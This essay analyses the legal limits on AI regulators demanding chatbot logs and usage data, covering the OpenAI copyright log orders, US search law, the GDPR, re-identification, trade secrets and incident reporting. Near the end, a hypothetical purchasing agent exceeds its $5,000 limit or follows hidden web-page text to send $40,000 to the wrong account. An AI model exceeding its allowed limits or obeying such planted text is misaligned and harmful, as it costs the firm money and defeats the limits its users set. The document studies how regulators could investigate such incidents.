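Users have little control over their data once a company has kept it. The New York Times and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their articles. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted.

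In November Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations without users' names. OpenAI objected that it knew of no court that had ordered disclosure of personal information on this scale (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025)). Wang refused to reconsider, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Wang relied on three safeguards: a sample in place of tens of billions of logs, the removal of identifying details, and a court order limiting how the parties could use the data. Two months later she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

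OpenAI had offered to search the 20 million conversations itself and hand over only those involving the publishers' work. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the judges rejected this, partly because the other conversations could bear on OpenAI's fair-use defence. A regulator would also need the other conversations, or at least a count of them, to calculate a rate.

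In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that about 19 billion automatic redactions to remove personal details had left the sample almost unusable. That would be about 950 redactions per conversation. They also accused the company of deleting logs and of hiding for two years that it could already search its data. OpenAI said the claim that it had hidden evidence was false. In August it told the court that it had neither broken the preservation order nor misrepresented its ability to search, according to Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026).

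These orders show that a court can override a promise to delete data, but they came from a private lawsuit, so they do not show what a regulator may demand. If a regulator stored conversations, litigants could ask for its copy too, unless the law that set up the regulator protected that copy.

### Bulk demands under US law

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches of a company's records as well as a person's home. Los Angeles used to require hotels to show their guest records to any police officer on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months. The US Supreme Court struck down this requirement in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) because owners could not take an objection to a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty. The ruling did not affect the duty to keep the records. The Court also indicated that an administrative subpoena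 would be enough. An official can issue one without evidence of a violation, and the business can challenge it before facing a penalty.

An AI law could satisfy this ruling by letting a company contest a demand before it faces a fine. The law probably could not avoid the requirement, because the Court has applied a looser standard to only four industries with a history of close oversight: liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards. AI may be dangerous enough to qualify for that standard, but it has no such history.

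The amount of data a regulator demands also matters. In 2018 New York City passed a law requiring Airbnb and similar companies to report every short-term rental each month, with the host's name, address, phone number and income. Airbnb and a competitor sued, and in January 2019 a federal judge blocked the law before it took effect. The judge objected that the city wanted almost a full copy of the companies' local databases every month, indefinitely, whether or not it suspected anyone. The city had previously sent the two companies only 15 targeted subpoenas, so it could not easily argue that subpoenas had failed. The judge warned that the city's reasoning would also justify collecting all residents' medical records to look for fraud.

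Requiring a monthly copy of every AI conversation would resemble New York's demand on Airbnb and would very likely fail for the same reasons. Monthly totals are a much smaller request and fit the usual test for a subpoena, that it should be limited in scope, relevant and specific. New York settled with Airbnb in 2020 and adopted narrower, quarterly reports.

These two cases concerned the companies' rights, but users also have rights, and the law on those is changing. Los Angeles required scooter rental companies to send it the location of every scooter and the start, end and route of every trip, without riders' names. A rider sued, and the Ninth Circuit held in *Sanchez v. LADOT* (2022) that the city had not searched him, because he had voluntarily given his location to the rental company. The court also refused to treat the collection as a search merely because someone might later combine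 the data with other records and identify him. ZwillGen's *Administrative Requirement for E-Scooter Location Records Not a Fourth Amendment Search* (2022) notes that police might still need a warrant for one named customer's trips.

The Supreme Court has since weakened part of that reasoning in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a robbery had obtained a warrant for Google's records of the phones near a credit union. The Court held that obtaining the records was a search, even though users had turned on the location service themselves. It compared the records to emails and documents, which people regard as their own even when a company stores them. A chat log is surely closer to an email than to a scooter trip. The first batch of data from Google had no names attached, so removing names may not be enough to avoid a search.

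Chatrie does not settle what a safety regulator may do, because it concerned police looking for a criminal. Courts usually apply the easier test from the hotel case when the main purpose of a demand is not fighting crime. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) adds that a statute already requires a warrant for stored content, although how it applies to chatbot conversations is uncertain. A US regulator's authority to demand totals is therefore fairly secure, but its authority to demand what people typed is much less certain.

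A company can respond to demands for data by no longer holding it. In 2025 Google moved location histories from its servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer warrants for them. AI developers could likewise stop storing conversations if regulators asked for too many. That would protect users' privacy, but it would also leave investigators without the records they need after an incident.

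### Data protection in the European Union

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not a regulator's demand counts as a search. It allows a company to give personal data to an authority when the law requires it, but the authority may collect only what it needs for a specific purpose. The GDPR gives extra protection to information about health, sexuality, religion and politics, which is common in chat logs. A parallel regulation binds the European Commission, so its AI Office must follow similar rules when it uses its powers under the AI Act.

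The EU's Court of Justice applied these rules to a bulk demand in 2022. Latvia's tax authority had told a website to send it details of its car advertisements every month, including sellers' phone numbers. The court held that the GDPR covered the request, and that the authority could ask for the data only if, and for as long as, it needed them for a specific purpose. This leaves more room for regular reports than the New York ruling did, but an authority would struggle to justify an open-ended collection of conversations.

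Truly anonymous totals fall outside the GDPR. Conversations without names usually do not, since the text itself may show who wrote it.

### Identifying people from small groups

A man's job, town and rare illness can together identify him without his name. Location data can also identify people. The rider in the Los Angeles case cited research finding that half of the people in a dataset could be identified from two random points. ACLU of Northern California's *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation (Data Surveillance)* gives the example of a trip from someone's home to a therapist's office.

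Reporting only totals reduces the privacy risk, but carelessly chosen tables can still expose someone. Suppose a chatbot company reports that 61 users in a small town had conversations about suicidal thoughts last month. A second table, which excludes people who log in through the local college, gives 60. Both figures pass a minimum group size of 50, but subtracting one from the other shows that exactly one user at the college had such a conversation. A teacher who knew that a student was struggling might guess who it was.

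The company could prevent this by rounding both figures to 60. But rounding every figure to the nearest ten would also report four deaths as zero. Minimum group sizes hide rare harms too, which Anthropic acknowledged when it turned them off in Clio for its own safety work. A regulator could receive exact counts of serious incidents in confidence and publish only rounded ones. This would protect people's privacy from their neighbours and employers, but not from the regulator.

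### Police and other agencies

A government that collects data to make AI safer may later want to use the data for other purposes. Tax officials, immigration officers and police could find useful admissions in chat logs that users would never have agreed to share with them. The judge in the New York case noted that the city's law put no meaningful limit on sharing hosts' details with other offices.

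A legal ban on using the data for other purposes is the natural remedy. It could also help the regulator in court, because a body that routinely passed conversations to the police would find it harder to argue that it was not investigating crime. But an absolute ban would be hard to keep. If an official studying a failed safeguard read a conversation in which a user planned a murder, few legislatures would want her to stay silent, and even the confidential system for pilots makes an exception for crimes. An exception for every crime would be far too broad for chatbots, since people also ask them about illegal drugs and expired visas, so it would be better to cover only imminent threats to someone's life.

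Such a limit belongs in a statute, because an agency can change its own policy. A later legislature could still repeal the statute and open records that people had created under the old rules. The only complete protection is to delete the conversations once an investigation ends.

### Trade secrets and rivals

Companies have good reasons to hide usage figures. Published figures for each model could expose gaps in the market and show a rival whether a price cut or a new version had worked.

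US public-records law addresses much of the commercial objection. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the federal government could withhold each shop's food stamp revenue from a South Dakota newspaper that had requested it. Those figures are very similar to data on how much customers use each AI product. Under the ruling, information is confidential at least when a company normally keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The company does not have to prove that publication would cause it substantial competitive harm.

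If a regulator keeps companies' figures confidential, outsiders cannot check them, as they could not check most of Tesla's crash narratives. The regulator could publish totals for the whole industry instead, but this works badly when there are few companies. If only two sell a certain kind of agent, each can subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's. Publishing the figures a year late would make them less useful to rivals and still let researchers study trends.

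Companies could also argue that forced disclosure is a taking of their property, which the Constitution requires the government to pay for. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court agreed that a trade secret can be property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides, and the agency could publish some of the data and use them to assess rivals' products. The Court found that this could be a taking only for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised secrecy. When Monsanto submitted data after Congress changed the law, it knew the agency could use and disclose them in these ways.

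This is another reason for an AI regulator to announce its secrecy rules before the first report arrives. Even then, the pesticide case may not fully protect the regulator, because Monsanto submitted its data to get permission to sell, while AI developers usually need no permission. In 2002 a federal appeals court held that a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette ingredients was an unconstitutional taking. The court objected mainly to publication, so the takings argument is much weaker against a regulator that keeps product-level figures confidential.

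### Whether companies would report less

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its paper *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that information sharing soon loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or giving rivals an advantage. The forum wants narrow definitions of a reportable incident, written with help from the companies that must report, and enough time for thorough analysis. It thinks near misses should generally be reported through voluntary channels.

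The forum has run such a channel since its members signed an agreement in March 2025. Members share information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities, and may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes. The forum says this has led to concrete improvements, but its paper does not describe any. The forum told a NIST workshop on 14 May that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

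The paper's case for narrow definitions is sound, since reports based on vague ones could not be compared. Its case for leaving near misses to voluntary channels is weaker. Within weeks of the paper's publication, staff at OpenAI, a member, saw several warning signs of the Hugging Face breach and misjudged them. A company cannot voluntarily report a warning that none of its staff recognise. The worry about deadlines has a simple answer, because the EU already accepts an incomplete first report.

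Hoefer explains why companies worry about candour even when they have nothing to hide from a regulator. A good report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which a plaintiff also has to prove. The best evidence that fear suppresses reports is the FAA's early near-miss scheme, which collapsed after the agency withdrew immunity. But pilots were reporting their own mistakes, and a company with a legal duty to report is in a different position. Drug makers file huge numbers of reports that plaintiffs' lawyers can read, with little more protection than a rule that a report is not an admission of fault.

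Legal protection for incident reports can also hide wrongdoing. If the protection is broad, a developer that knowingly shipped a faulty agent might escape punishment by reporting the first theft promptly. Moran's bill would keep the report out of court but let plaintiffs use independent evidence. The ChatGPT litigation suggests that determined plaintiffs can get a good deal of such evidence, since the publishers won access to millions of logs and to parts of a private journal kept by OpenAI's president.

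Plaintiffs like these have lawyers and know that they have a claim. Protecting reports from lawsuits is most likely to hurt victims who never hear of the incident, so a law that does this should also make companies tell the people they harmed. The NTSB's rules are a sensible model for what to protect. Federal law keeps the board's conclusions about an accident out of lawsuits for damages, but plaintiffs can use its investigators' factual reports. An AI law could likewise protect a company's analysis of its mistakes but let plaintiffs use the logs, dates and warnings. It could also deny protection to companies that reported late or acted deliberately.

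Some companies would still write cautious reports. This drawback is acceptable for serious incidents, where the facts matter most and someone outside the company may know them. It is less acceptable for near misses, which usually have no outside witness, so stronger protection makes more sense for those reports.

### A central store of failures

A regulator that collected every developer's failure reports would hold a list of attacks that work. A report on a failed safeguard has to explain how someone got past it, and the same method may work against other products until their developers fix them. In 2015 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, disclosed that an intruder had read its private reports of security bugs and had probably used one to attack Firefox users. A collection of reports from the whole AI industry would be a more valuable target, and by 2026 AI agents could be among the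 intruders.

The regulator does not need the full method for bypassing a safeguard at once. A developer could report that a bypass happened, how serious it was and which products it affected, and keep the exact steps on its own system until the fault was fixed. An official could inspect them there. This arrangement would delay warnings to other developers, who might have the same weakness and need the details to find it. In an urgent case the regulator would have to pass on the method and accept the risk of a leak.

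### How well the remedies work

| Remedy | Where it helps most | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Totals only | Private conversations, police use | No explanation of a single incident |
| Minimum group sizes | Identification of individuals | Rare harms disappear, and tables can be subtracted |
| Queries run where the data are held | Bulk copying, a central store | The company controls the data and the computer |
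| Trusted third party | Rivals, browsing by the regulator | Courts can still order disclosure |
| Legal limits on use | Police use, candour | Exceptions, later changes to the law, shelter for wrongdoing |

Running queries on the developer's servers means the government doesn't need its own copy of the data, but it relies on a developer that has an interest in the results. The publishers' accusations against OpenAI are unproven, but a regulator should expect similar disputes. The regulator could write the program itself, plant test conversations to check that the program finds them, and have its own staff watch it run. The regulator would still have to trust that the developer had not already deleted the relevant logs.

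MITRE, which manages the ASIAS aviation safety data programme, is the best example of a trusted third party. NBAA's *Sharing Aviation Safety Data Is a Good Thing* (2017) says that in ten years ASIAS had no known security breach, its data led to no enforcement cases, and no airline left over privacy or security. The NBAA represents business aviation and was recruiting members for the programme, so this is a friendly account. However, auditors later criticised how little data inspectors could see, and did not complain of leaks. Airline records contain few intimate details. A body holding chat logs would attract far more subpoenas and would need a statutory right to refuse them.

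### What totals cannot explain

None of these remedies lets a regulator reconstruct an incident from totals. Suppose a firm's purchasing agent sends $40,000 to the wrong account. The developer's monthly figures show 50 million tasks, 5,000 blocked actions and one wrong payment. Those figures would be the same whichever of these things had happened:

- The agent ignored its $5,000 limit, and the developer needs to correct the model.
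- The firm had set the limit at $50,000 by mistake and needs to change its settings.
- Hidden text on a web page told the agent where to send the money, and both companies need better defences.
- The firm's own list of suppliers contained the wrong account number, and the agent did nothing wrong.

The regulator needs the agent's instructions, its permissions and a chronological record of its actions to tell these apart. The log may also contain the firm's prices and its employees' messages. More detailed totals would help only if someone had known in advance which details would matter.

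A workable rule for such cases would let the regulator request the records of one serious incident, with unrelated text removed, and let the company contest the request before any penalty. The person harmed will often want an investigation and can consent to it. Random samples are harder to settle. A regulator would need them to check whether a company's monitors are missing incidents, but it would have to read the conversations of people who had done nothing wrong and suffered no harm. No US court appears to have decided whether it may do so.
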